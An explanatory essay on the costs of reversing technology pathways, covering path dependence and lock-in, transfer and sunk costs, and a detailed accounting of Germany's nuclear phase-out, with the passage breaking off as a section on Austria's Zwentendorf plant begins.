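# Historical reversals of technology pathways and what they cost

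## What does it mean to reverse a technology pathway, and what counts as a cost?

A reversal of a technology pathway is a decision to stop, replace, or put new conditions on a technology that people are already developing or using. Governments have made most of the well-known reversals, and firms and scientists have made a few. The consequences have ranged from minor delays to costs of billions of euros a year.

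Five cases are documented well enough to compare. Germany abandoned a technology already in use. It shut down its working nuclear reactors under a phase-out, which is a scheduled reduction to zero or to a few exempted uses, and closed the last three in April 2023. Austria abandoned a technology before use, when voters decided in a November 1978 referendum that the finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf should never start. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that damage the ozone layer, are a case of substitution. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and industry moved to substitutes, meaning other technologies that do enough of the same job. Research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, ended up under conditional permission. Biologists called a moratorium (a pause for a whole field) on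 some experiments in 1974, and from 1976 the US National Institutes of Health allowed the work under safety guidelines. The fifth case is a temporary pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, in new US government funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch.

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) strategy ask about past reversals because governments and laboratories have to choose a course now, before much of the evidence on whether it was right arrives. They might, for example, speed up development, slow it, or restrict who may use the most capable systems. An early mistake matters more when it costs more to reverse, so the first decision should take the cost of a later change into account.

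### Why leaving a course costs anything

Reversing a technology pathway has costs because of what people did while they were following it. Economists use the term path dependence to describe how earlier choices make some later choices cheaper and others more expensive. A standard example is railway track, whose rails lie 1.435 metres apart on more than half of the world's routes. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked with the 1.435-metre width on primitive coal tramways near Newcastle, and he simply kept it when he built modern railways.

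Long-lived equipment is the simplest mechanism holding such a choice in place. The owner of an old machine has already paid for it, and will keep using it while it costs less to run than a better machine costs to buy and run. That effect ends when the machine wears out. None of the equipment from Stephenson's day is still in use, yet the gauge persists because track and wheels are complementary. A railway that replaces one must match it to the other, and almost no railway replaces both at once. Each line also gains from sharing its neighbours' gauge, since trains can then run from one line to the next.

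The economic historian Paul David made a similar argument about typewriters in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He held that QWERTY became the standard keyboard because typists' training and offices' purchases reinforced each other. Typing schools first taught touch-typing on QWERTY keyboards, offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices owned. According to Puffert, David named three conditions for this sort of persistence: parts that have to fit one another, returns that rise with the number of users, and investments that are hard to undo. The third makes any switch costly. The first two also make a gradual switch impractical, since one typist or one railway gains little by changing alone.

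Learning works in the same direction, because people who build and operate a technology find ways to make it cheaper and more reliable for later adopters. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives a simple model in which two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order, half of them favouring A and half B. In the numerical version that Puffert reproduces, adopters get a benefit of 10 from the technology they favour and 8 from the other, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its benefit. While the numbers of adopters stay close, everyone chooses the technology they favour. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even those who favour B get more from A, so B never gains another user. Chance decides which technology gets that far ahead. A small subsidy for B will not undo the result, because it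 would have to close the whole gap in benefit. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that an economy can lock itself by accident into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one.

Nuclear power is an industrial example that bears on two of the five cases. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow its neutrons, dominate the market despite a reputation as inferior to other designs. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes this largely to their early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy had picked light water for its submarines, so the design had a long head start when electricity companies began ordering reactors. *Pressuring light water*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in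 the first years of civilian nuclear power, but that pressurised light-water reactors were well ahead among plants under construction decades later. Whether light-water reactors are inferior is harder to check, because the rival designs never received comparable development.

The owners of existing equipment, skills and systems also organise to protect them. A firm with a plant, its workers and the town that collects taxes from it all know they stand to lose from a change of course, while most of those who would gain from an alternative that hardly exists yet don't know it. This last mechanism is political, whereas the others are technical or economic, and it tends to strengthen as the industry grows.

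### How often does the worse option win?

Liebowitz and Margolis are persistent critics of Arthur's conclusion. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that the past shapes any economy with durable goods, and that people sometimes regret choices that looked right on the evidence they had at the time. But they doubt that markets persist in a choice when someone knows it is inferior and could profit by changing it.

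They make their case with another of Arthur's numerical examples. For every adopter, A's payoff is 10 + *n*/10 after *n* adoptions of A, and B's is 4 + 3*n*/10 after *n* adoptions of B. The payoffs are equal at *n* = 30, and with 100 adopters B would be much better. But the first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 4, which makes A even more attractive to the next adopter, and nobody ever tries B.

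Liebowitz and Margolis object that this outcome requires people to know oddly little. If adopters can foresee that many others will follow, they choose B from the start. If somebody owns B, such as through a patent, the owner can sell it cheaply to early adopters and charge more later. The incentive to do so is strong in Arthur's own figures. Counting adopters in groups of ten, discounts totaling 90 would bring in the first twenty, and the last seventy of a hundred would get 840 more from B than from an A that nobody had adopted. The owner could collect part of that 840. The bad outcome can last only if someone who is able to see the better option still fails to profit from it.

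The evidence on the famous examples mostly favours the critics. David repeated a claim that typists who retrain on August Dvorak's rival keyboard recover the cost in about ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, supervised a US Navy study often cited in support of his layout. Ergonomic studies that they cite elsewhere put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, later found that each member of the QWERTY family of keyboards was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs. The VHS videocassette, another supposed case of an inferior winner, overtook Sony's Beta format despite Beta's two-year lead, most likely because VHS tapes ran longer.

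Puffert points out that the critics never answered David's account of the typing schools. He adds that the cases in the literature typically involve imperfect foresight, so nobody at the time could have corrected the outcome, and Liebowitz and Margolis's denial does not cover such cases. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence has subtler consequences for policy than its critics presume.

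The dispute affects what a reversal should be expected to cost. If markets usually settle on the best option available, a government that forces a change should expect a net cost. If they sometimes settle on a worse one by accident, a forced change may recover its cost. Neither presumption applies easily to the five cases, because public bodies or a scientific community took the decisive steps. Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that lock-in is "rare or nonexistent" is about markets, and they concede that less is known about other settings. In a market, someone who would gain from a change can try to buy out those who would lose. They note that where a state or an army controls the proceeds, nobody can write an enforceable contract of that kind, and poor solutions may last a long time.

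### Transfer cost

Leaving the old option has a cost whether or not it was the best one, and planners of flood defences have developed a way to estimate that cost. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviews 238 papers on a method that maps alternative sequences of measures over time. Planners who use it begin with flexible steps, to avoid building too much or too early, and switch to other measures when conditions require.

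Each such move has a transfer cost, which is the extra cost of moving from one course of action to another and depends on the order and timing of earlier choices. It includes the cost of removing earlier works and any amount they add to, or save on, the cost of the new measure. Removal can be a small part of the expense. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, cost €450 million in the 1990s. If the sea rises faster than its designers expected, the barrier may have to close so often that it obstructs the harbour, which would end its working life about 25 years early. Replacing it would cost roughly €956 million, including only €10 million for dismantling. If retired early in this way, the barrier would be a stranded asset, meaning equipment, skill or knowledge that loses its value before the end of its useful life because the course has changed.

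A stylised case based on the Waal, a river in the Netherlands, shows how the order of decisions enters the sum. The river floods the surrounding land once the inflow exceeds 14,000 cubic metres per second. Climate change raises the flow that the defences must handle to 20,000, over 80 years in a fast scenario and 100 years in a slow one. Planners can raise the dike by half a metre (the low dike) or by a full metre (the high dike). They can also widen the riverbed on a small or a large scale, a policy known in the Netherlands as room for the river. The low dike and the small widening each cope with flows of up to 17,000 cubic metres per second, and beyond that the planners have to add something. This gives six pathways. Two of them build the high dike or the large widening at once:

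- the high dike
- the large widening
- the low dike, raised later to the high dike
- the low dike, then the small widening
- the small widening, then the low dike
- the small widening, then the large widening

All six end with the same capacity.

The analysts compared the pathways by net present value, in a hypothetical unit of money. Net present value is the sum of each year's benefits minus its costs, discounted at 3 per cent a year, so an amount *t* years away is divided by 1.03 to the power *t*. The benefits are mainly avoided flood damage, which grows by 2 per cent a year with the economy. Widening the river also brings a small environmental benefit. Raising a dike costs less than widening a river, but raising it in two steps costs more than raising it all at once.

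Transfer cost arises because people build on protected land. Once there are houses behind a raised dike, anyone who wants to widen the river must move the dike, clear the houses and rebuild them elsewhere. This cost grows with the town and the economy, so discounting reduces it less than it would a fixed cost. A cost that grows by 2 per cent a year and falls due in 40 years has a present value of about two thirds of what it would be if due today, whereas the present value of a fixed cost due in 40 years is less than a third of its amount.

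Over 40 years, no measure reaches its limit and no transfer takes place. The low dike ranks first, and the high dike and the large widening rank last because they provide protection that isn't needed yet. Over 80 years, the best pathway starts with the small widening and adds the low dike later. Building the dike first produces the same works but is worth less, because houses are in the way by the time the widening starts. When the analysts left out transfer costs, the two orders ranked about the same.

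These rankings depend on the assumptions. Without the environmental benefits of widening, the low dike is again the preferred first step. With a higher discount rate and no faster growth, raising the dike in two steps ranks first. Planners can also lower the transfer cost, for instance by zoning land so that nobody builds where the river may need to go. A flexible plan also relies on somebody carrying out the later steps. In New Zealand, stakeholders preferred a more robust measure straight away, even at the risk of building too much, because they did not trust that further action would follow. Haasnoot and colleagues likewise list the number of actors and the differences in their values among the method's continuing difficulties, and those difficulties are likely to be worse for a technology that involves many firms and states.

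### Sunk cost

Transfer cost concerns money that a decision can still affect. Sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover, so it should not affect the choice between continuing and stopping. The $48 million spent on the Optima Lake Dam in Oklahoma is a sunk cost. The dam was completed in 1978 but has never gone into use, because the climate proved dry and the economy upstream developed in unforeseen ways.

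Suppose a plant cost 10 to build and would cost 3 to run for the rest of its life. Getting the same output from another source would cost 5, dismantling the plant early would cost 0.5, and selling its reusable parts would bring in 1. Stopping would then cost 5 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5, compared with 3 for continuing, so the reversal would cost 1.5. The 10 already spent on construction doesn't affect this result.

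The answer depends on the date of the decision. Before construction starts, going ahead costs 10 + 3 = 13 and output from elsewhere costs 5, so dropping the plan saves 8. If the builders have already spent 6 and have 4 still to spend, with dismantling and salvage as before, finishing and running the plant costs 7 and stopping costs 4.5, so stopping saves 2.5. After completion, stopping costs 1.5 more than running the plant.

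The 10 still matters to the people who paid it, but it bears on a different question, whether the plant should have been built. An owner who closes a plant early also writes off its remaining book value. Adding that write-off to the cost of replacement would count the same loss twice, because the plant's value to its owner came only from its future output. If that output would have sold for 5, the owner loses 5 in sales, saves 3 in running costs, pays 0.5 for dismantling and gets 1 for the parts. The owner is 1.5 worse off, which is the whole cost of the reversal. If the state pays the owner 1.5 in compensation, taxpayers bear that cost instead, and the total stays the same.

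### A ledger for every case

The example so far includes only private cost, which falls on those who produce or buy the technology. External cost falls on others, as when smoke from a power station makes its neighbours ill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the replacement output comes from a coal plant whose smoke does harm worth 2, and that the closed plant carried an accident risk worth 0.5. Adding the private cost of 1.5, the cost to society is 1.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 3. If the substitute were cleaner or the closed plant more dangerous, the total could fall below zero, and the reversal would be a net gain.

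The ledger below includes all of these items. It also includes delay, which hardly matters in the invented example but may be the main loss when scientists stop an experiment.

| Entry | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The cost of a substitute, less the running costs saved on the old technology | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Write-offs and compensation | Dismantling less salvage; accounting losses and payments to owners stand beside the total, to avoid double counting | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
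| Delay | The value of output, products or findings that arrive late or never | 0 |
| External harm | Harm to third parties from the substitute, or from going without the technology | 2 |
| Harm avoided | Damage or risk that the reversal removed | −0.5 |
| Who pays | The division of the total among owners, customers, taxpayers and bystanders | Owner loses 1.5; the coal plant's neighbours lose 2; the closed plant's neighbours gain 0.5 |

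Some entries are easier to measure than others. Compensation payments are usually on the public record, but replacement, delay and both kinds of harm have to be estimated against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the reversal. Some of Germany's older reactors might have closed anyway, and a laboratory that had to stop one experiment might have found another of equal value. Harm avoided is usually the least certain entry, because accidents that a reversal prevented cannot be observed.

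## What did Germany's nuclear phase-out cost?

Germany closed all seventeen of its nuclear reactors between 2011 and 2023. The most detailed estimates of the cost to society range from €3 billion to €8 billion a year up to 2019. Most of that cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal-fired power stations replaced much of the reactors' output. The government also agreed to pay the reactors' owners about €2.4 billion in total. The annual estimate depends on what Germany would have done otherwise, which is hard to determine because its governments adopted three different nuclear policies between 2000 and 2011.

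### Two exits and an extension

German companies opened their first nuclear power stations in the 1960s and their last reactor in 1989, and by 2010 nuclear power supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Protests began in the 1970s and grew after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which spread radioactive fallout over much of Germany. In 1998 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office under Gerhard Schröder. By 2000 it had negotiated a phase-out with the operators, and this became law in 2002.

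The law banned new reactors and capped the amount of electricity that each existing one could still produce. Operators could transfer unused amounts between reactors. Under this plan, the last reactor would have closed in about 2022. Because the law limited output rather than setting closure dates, a reactor idle for repairs kept its allowance. The companies had also agreed to the terms, so they had little reason to sue.

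Angela Merkel's government changed course in autumn 2010 and extended the reactors' lifetimes, which moved the last closure into the 2030s. In return, the companies had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) reports that some 250,000 people joined protests across Germany in the days and weeks after the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011. The government suspended the extension almost at once and took eight older reactors offline.

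On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted to close those eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. One reactor closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, which left six for the final stage. The last three, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, closed on 15 April 2023 (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025, *Nuclear phase-out*).

### What the government paid the owners

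The 2011 law ended nuclear power at about the same time as the 2002 law would have, but it set fixed shutdown dates, which caused most of the legal trouble. Swedish state-owned Vattenfall and the German company RWE still held rights to produce electricity under the 2002 law. The new dates left them without enough reactors of their own to use those rights, whereas their competitors could use theirs. Cancelling the extension led to a separate claim, because some companies had invested in their plants during the months when they expected to run them into the 2030s.

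In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the phase-out but required compensation for such losses. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that the government amended the Atomic Energy Act in 2018 and agreed to pay up to €1 billion. In September 2020 the court found that the amendment did not meet the guidelines from its 2016 ruling. The amendment also needed the European Commission's approval, and the companies would have learned the exact amount only in 2023.

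The government and the four companies reached a settlement in 2021:

| Company | Payment (€ million) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Production rights it could not use |
| RWE | 880 | Production rights it could not use, and some investments |
| EnBW | 80 | Investments made because of the extension |
| E.ON/PreussenElektra | 42.5 | Investments made because of the extension |
| Total | 2,427.5 | |

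Clean Energy Wire reports that about €2.3 billion of the total is for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could not produce in their own plants. The rest is for investments that lost their value when parliament withdrew the lifetime extension, and Greentech Media confirms that this includes part of RWE's payment. Extending the lifetimes and cancelling the extension within months created a claim that the 2002 exit had avoided, but that claim accounts for only about 5 per cent of the total. The other 95 per cent results from the fixed shutdown dates, which would have caused the same problem even without the extension.

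Vattenfall had also brought a case against Germany at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, an arbitration body in the World Bank Group. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the companies agreed to withdraw all pending lawsuits, including that arbitration, and to take no further legal action. Vattenfall did not consider the settlement generous. In a statement in IndustryEMEA's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, it called the payment a "conservative implementation" of the court's decisions and noted that it is subject to tax.

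The settlement shifted only part of the owners' loss to taxpayers. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that operating profits from nuclear power fell by $1.6 billion a year between 2011 and 2017. The settlement, worth about $2.9 billion at the time, equals less than two years of those lost profits. But the owners would have paid a large part of those profits in fuel tax if the reactors had stayed open. The four companies also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed.

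Dismantling reactors and storing their waste is also expensive, but Germany would have faced most of that cost without the exit. Every reactor has to be dismantled eventually, and the waste it has already produced needs storage whether it closes in 2011 or 2035. Closing early brings dismantling forward and reduces further waste. Suppose that dismantling a reactor costs €1 billion. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the present value of that cost is €1 billion if it falls due today and about €740 million if it falls due in ten years. Closing ten years early therefore adds about €260 million, minus the cost of storing the waste that the reactor would have produced in those ten years.

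### What took the reactors' place

It is harder to estimate how the electricity system would have run with the reactors still in it. Jarvis and colleagues began with a simple comparison of the twelve months before and after 15 March 2011, the day the eight reactors went offline. At similar levels of demand, nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours in an average hour. Output from hard coal rose by 2 to 3 gigawatt-hours and output from gas by about 2. Output from lignite, a soft brown coal, rose by about 1 when demand was low.

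This comparison gives totals for each fuel, but the harm a coal plant does depends on its filters and on how many people live nearby. The comparison also becomes less reliable with time after March 2011, since coal prices fell steeply over the next four years and coal and gas plants opened and closed for other reasons. Hourly figures for individual plants did not exist before 2015.

The researchers therefore trained a random forest, a machine-learning model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly observations. The model uses electricity demand, weather, fuel costs, the availability of other plants and each plant's own characteristics to predict how much of its capacity a plant will use in a given hour. The researchers treated each point where power lines cross the German border as another plant, with imports as its output. Wind and solar plants produce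 whenever the weather allows, so the researchers subtracted their output from demand and used the model to divide the rest among the other plants.

They then ran the model twice for each hour up to the end of 2017. One run used the demand that the plants actually faced. The other subtracted from that demand the electricity that the ten reactors closed by 2017 would have produced, assuming they ran at 80 per cent of capacity on average. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. In the model, keeping a reactor open has much the same effect as a windy day, because both leave less demand for the other plants to meet. Data from after the 2011 closures can therefore still help estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors.

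On data it had not been trained on, the model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 per cent of the variation in their annual averages, compared with 37 and 63 per cent for a simple linear regression. The figure for annual averages is the relevant one because the cost estimates use them. But the method does not yield conventional margins of error, and its main version assumes that the phase-out did not change which other plants existed.

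The phase-out reduced nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and nearly all of the remaining 6 came from lignite. Hard coal and lignite together supplied about two thirds of the replacement. Wholesale electricity prices rose by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or about 4 per cent.

That small effect on prices agrees with earlier work. Kunz and Weigt (2014) compared forecasts with what happened from 2011 to 2013 and found that the phase-out had gone ahead without major disturbance. An electricity system can lose eight reactors without trouble for its customers while the smoke from its coal plants does considerable harm.

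### Deaths, carbon and the risk of an accident

Burning more coal and gas cost about 1,100 additional lives a year, according to Jarvis and colleagues. They valued each at $7.9 million, a figure for Germany derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, which gives $8.7 billion a year. Carbon dioxide emissions were higher by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13 per cent, and at $50 a tonne that adds $1.8 billion. The ledger for an average year then looks like this, in 2017 dollars:

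| Entry | Germany, annual average for 2011–2017 |
|---|---|
| Replacement | $1.6 billion in higher operating costs, including imports |
| Write-offs and compensation | Not in the annual total; the €2.4 billion settlement stands beside it |
| Delay | No separate estimate |
| External harm | $8.7 billion for deaths, $1.8 billion for climate damage, $0.2 billion for illness |
| Harm avoided | −$0.2 billion for accident risk and waste |
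| Who pays | Mostly people who breathe the smoke; also electricity customers and nuclear owners, while owners of coal plants gain |
| Total | $12.2 billion (the rounded entries add up to 12.1) |

The estimate of the operating cost is fairly reliable, because an early estimate that used a different method is close to it. *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a set of slides from CGEMP, an energy research centre at Paris-Dauphine University, puts the direct cost of losing 1,804 terawatt-hours of output at €58 billion. That appears to include €12.6 billion that consumers lose through higher prices, most of which goes to other electricity producers. Without it, replacing the lost output costs about €46 billion, or €25 per megawatt-hour. The figures from Jarvis and colleagues work out to about $30 per megawatt-hour.

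The mortality estimate is much less certain, and it makes up over 70 per cent of the total. Its damage figures come largely from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, an alliance that campaigns against coal power. For each German plant, the researchers used the report's estimate for the nearest available location. A second method, based on readings from air pollution monitors near each plant and European research linking pollution to mortality, gave $4.3 billion a year, about half as much. The researchers describe the two results as remarkably consistent and prefer the larger one because, they say, it includes more pollutants and better accounts for how pollution travels. The second method counts only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, so its estimate should be lower. Even so, the difference between the two estimates matters more to the total than any other item in the table.

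The total also depends on the value placed on a life. It falls from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion if each life is valued at $3 million, a figure the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has used for Germany. The climate entry is also open to question. Power stations in the European Union need permits for their carbon dioxide, and the number of permits is limited, so some of Germany's extra emissions may have led to lower emissions elsewhere.

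The closures also avoided some of the external costs of nuclear accidents and waste, which earlier studies put at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. Jarvis and colleagues used $3 per megawatt-hour, or $0.2 billion a year, and then tried $30, or about $2 billion a year. The phase-out had a net cost under both assumptions.

They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore pay for itself only if it averted a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale in Germany. One study they cite puts the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world at 50 per cent over 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so even the 60-year figure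 implies a chance of only about 1 per cent in Germany over the 21 years.

The break-even calculation assumes that the cost stays at $12 billion until 2032, which later evidence makes doubtful. If the cost was instead €3 billion a year and ended after nine years, the total would be €27 billion and the break-even chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The exit would still fail the test, but by a factor of four instead of more than thirty. A government strongly averse to catastrophes, or one that distrusted the published accident rates, could defend the exit on these lower figures. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German residents supported the exit.

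### Why the estimate fell from $12 billion to €3–8 billion

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), the peer-reviewed version published three years later, gives a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Its conclusions are otherwise the same: coal and imports replaced most of the lost output, and deaths from air pollution make up most of the cost.

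The change of currency explains only a little of the difference, since $12.2 billion was worth just under €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. In his summary, *Out of phase*, co-author Deschenes (2022) mentions two changes in the analysis. The data now run to 2019 instead of 2017, and the results account for faster investment in renewable energy due to the phase-out. He does not say how much each change contributed, or why the result is now a range.

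In a sensitivity test in the 2019 paper, the cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion when the researchers assumed that the exit had led to an additional 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the decade. Combining that assumption with the lower value of a life would bring the cost to between $5 billion and $6 billion, or about €5 billion, which is within the 2022 article's range. The article may have reached its figures differently, but defensible assumptions can halve the estimate without any change in what the power plants did.

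The two versions also present accident risk differently. The working paper puts a price on accidents and waste and subtracts it. The abstract of the 2022 article instead concludes that policymakers "would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident" to find the exit worthwhile. Deschenes acknowledges that the benefits of closing reactors are hard to quantify. For the period up to 2019, €3 billion to €8 billion is the better estimate because it passed peer review and rests on more years of data.

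Neither version's annual total includes investment. The exit saved about $10 billion in refurbishment, or roughly €500 million per reactor, that would have been needed to keep the reactors open for longer. Replacing them required new coal or gas capacity that might cost $8 billion to $28 billion by 2030. The net effect ranges from a saving of $2 billion to a cost of $18 billion, spread over about two decades.

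### Did the exit speed up renewable energy?

The main objection to these estimates is that the exit also encouraged investment in wind and solar power. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the phase-out substantially accelerated this investment after 2011, which lowered the price of clean technology worldwide. It concludes that the charge of higher emissions therefore "does not seem valid".

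Part of this is plausible. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent of production. The additional 30 terawatt-hours in the test above represent that difference and reduced the cost by about 15 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues regard this as an upper bound. Owners of German wind and solar plants received a guaranteed price for their electricity, so the slightly higher market price after the closures gave them little reason to build more. The effect on prices in the rest of the world is harder to dismiss, but nobody in this dispute has measured how much of it came from closing reactors rather than from subsidies Germany was already paying.

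The strongest evidence that the harm was temporary comes from Loiacono and colleagues, who compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries whose emissions had closely followed Germany's before 2011. Czechia made up 52 per cent of it and the Netherlands 31 per cent, with smaller shares for France, Sweden and Spain. After 2011 Germany's emissions from coal, oil and gas rose for two years and stayed well above synthetic Germany's until 2017. The gap then narrowed and had nearly disappeared by 2021. It reopened slightly in 2022 and 2023, but by no more than it had varied before 2011. Loiacono and colleagues attribute the convergence to Germany's stronger growth in renewables.

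This result calls for caution because the study measures emissions from the whole economy, including cars and heating. A check with a second method gave an increase of 0.51 tonnes per person a year for 2011 to 2017, or some 42 million tonnes for a population of about 81 million. That is not far from the 36 million tonnes that Jarvis and colleagues found in power stations alone. But oil was the only fuel with a statistically significant increase, and it accounted for more than half of the total. German power stations burn very little oil, so much of the increase probably has nothing to do with reactors.

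The method also requires that the phase-out did not affect the comparison countries, but several of them sell electricity to Germany. If their plants burned more coal to supply German customers, synthetic Germany's emissions also rose, and the measured gap is too small.

The convergence also concerns a different question from the one Jarvis and colleagues asked. By 2023 Germany's emissions per person were about what one would expect from comparable countries, but the closures may still have been raising them. If Germany had built the same wind and solar plants and kept its reactors, it would have burned less coal and gas. The exit was no longer raising emissions by 2023 only if Germany would have built much less renewable capacity without it. Some of the growth in renewables surely had other causes, since the wider energy transition had its own climate targets and subsidies, and Germany was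 already ahead of the comparison group in renewables from 2005.

### Should coal have closed first?

Many critics accept that Germany could do without nuclear power but say it closed its plants in the wrong order. The 2019 estimates support them. Each year, the additional coal and gas power came to about 43 terawatt-hours and caused about 1,100 deaths, or 26 per terawatt-hour. The expected harm from the reactors was tiny by comparison. As with the dike and the riverbed on the Waal, the same measures have worse results in one order than in the other.

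Germany cut coal power quickly. *Assessing the decarbonization of electricity generation in major emitting countries* reports that coal-fired output fell by 138 terawatt-hours, or 51 per cent, between 2015 and 2020. Nuclear output fell from 92 to 64 terawatt-hours over the same years. Coal could have declined earlier and further if the closed reactors had kept running.

Closing coal plants before nuclear plants would have been harder to get through parliament. Germany had a law to end nuclear power from 2002 but none to end coal power until 2020, and coal had the workers, towns and companies that usually defend an established industry. The nuclear closures strengthened the coal industry for a time by raising operating profits by 17 per cent at lignite plants and 64 per cent at hard coal plants. The estimates show that closing coal first would have been better for public health, but not that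 a German government could have done it in 2011.

### The energy crisis and the years after the last closures

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the final closures more expensive. Deschenes reports that Germany was then getting 55 per cent of its natural gas, more than half of its hard coal and 35 per cent of its crude oil from Russia. The government planned to stop importing Russian coal and oil by the end of 2022 and Russian gas by summer 2024. The last three reactors were also due to close by the end of 2022. The government confirmed the phase-out but let them run for another three and a half months.

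Those three reactors could have produced roughly 30 terawatt-hours a year, a little over half of the average annual loss between 2011 and 2017. That output would have been worth far more than before in a year when gas was scarce and expensive. The estimate of $1.6 billion for higher operating costs comes from a period when coal became cheaper, so it is a poor guide to 2022 and 2023. Jarvis and his co-authors did not put a value on security of supply, and their analysis stops at 2019, so their range omits what may have been the phase-out's most expensive years for electricity customers.

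Estimates that extend to 2023 concentrate on emissions and health. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, used hourly generation data and concluded that without the closures Germany would have avoided 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and 5,800 deaths. Fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 per cent of its electricity in 2023 instead of the reported 46.9 per cent. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its death toll averages fewer than 500 a year from 2011 to 2023, less than half the figure in the 2019 working paper. Its greenhouse gas total is smaller than Jarvis and colleagues' annual figure would give for 2011 to 2017 alone.

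WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2025 report from an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives a much larger figure, valuing the additional carbon dioxide at €74 billion at a price of €78 a tonne. That implies about 950 million tonnes, four times the preprint's figure, although two of the preprint's authors also worked on the report. Another edition, by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, puts the lost output at 800 terawatt-hours and says that coal replaced 98 per cent of it. Coal power emits about 0.82 tonnes per megawatt-hour according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so replacing all 800 terawatt-hours with coal would add only about 660 million tonnes. The 98 per cent share also conflicts with the finding that gas and imports supplied about a third of the replacement up to 2017. These discrepancies make the €74 billion figure too unreliable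 to use.

### Emblemsvåg's counterfactual

The largest claimed cost is financial. *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) compares Germany's energy policy from 2002 to 2022 with an alternative in which the country kept its reactors and possibly built more. Emblemsvåg put spending on the energy transition at €387 billion and the associated subsidies at about €310 billion, for a total of €696 billion. He concluded that Germany would have saved about €600 billion by keeping the reactors it had in 2002, or €332 billion if it had also built new ones.

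Wietschel, Breitschopf and three colleagues from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes replied in *Critical response to the scientific article* that Emblemsvåg had counted most of the spending twice. They explain that the owner of a wind farm pays to build it and then recovers the money through a subsidised price, so the subsidy is not an additional cost. If parents contribute €200 to their child's monthly car payment of €300, the car still costs €300 a month. They also say that Emblemsvåg included subsidies for renewables while counting only expenditure for nuclear power, and that he seems to have overstated the cost of wind power in 2002 by a factor of about four. They did not check the rest of his data.

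The double-counting objection is sound and removes most of the result. The larger saving exceeds all Germany's spending on the renewable plants, which cannot be right if the alternative was not to build them. Subtracting the €309 billion of subsidies that the critics identify from both figures leaves a saving of about €290 billion with the existing reactors and about €23 billion with new ones. Both results are rough because some subsidies became profits for the owners, and Emblemsvåg says he does not know how much.

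Even a corrected figure would not measure the cost of the phase-out. It compares two ways of supplying a country with electricity over twenty years, and much of the spending on renewables would have gone ahead even if the reactors had stayed open, to replace coal and gas. Wietschel and colleagues say a proper comparison would be between the full cost of the energy system with nuclear power and its full cost without it.

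## What did Austria lose by never starting Zwentendorf?

Austria spent about 8 billion schillings, or roughly €2.1 billion at 2025 prices, on a nuclear power station that never produced electricity. That money was already a sunk cost when voters rejected the plant in 1978. By rejecting it, Austria gave up the electricity the plant would have generated, and nobody seems to have estimated what it cost to replace it.

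### How a finished plant came to a vote

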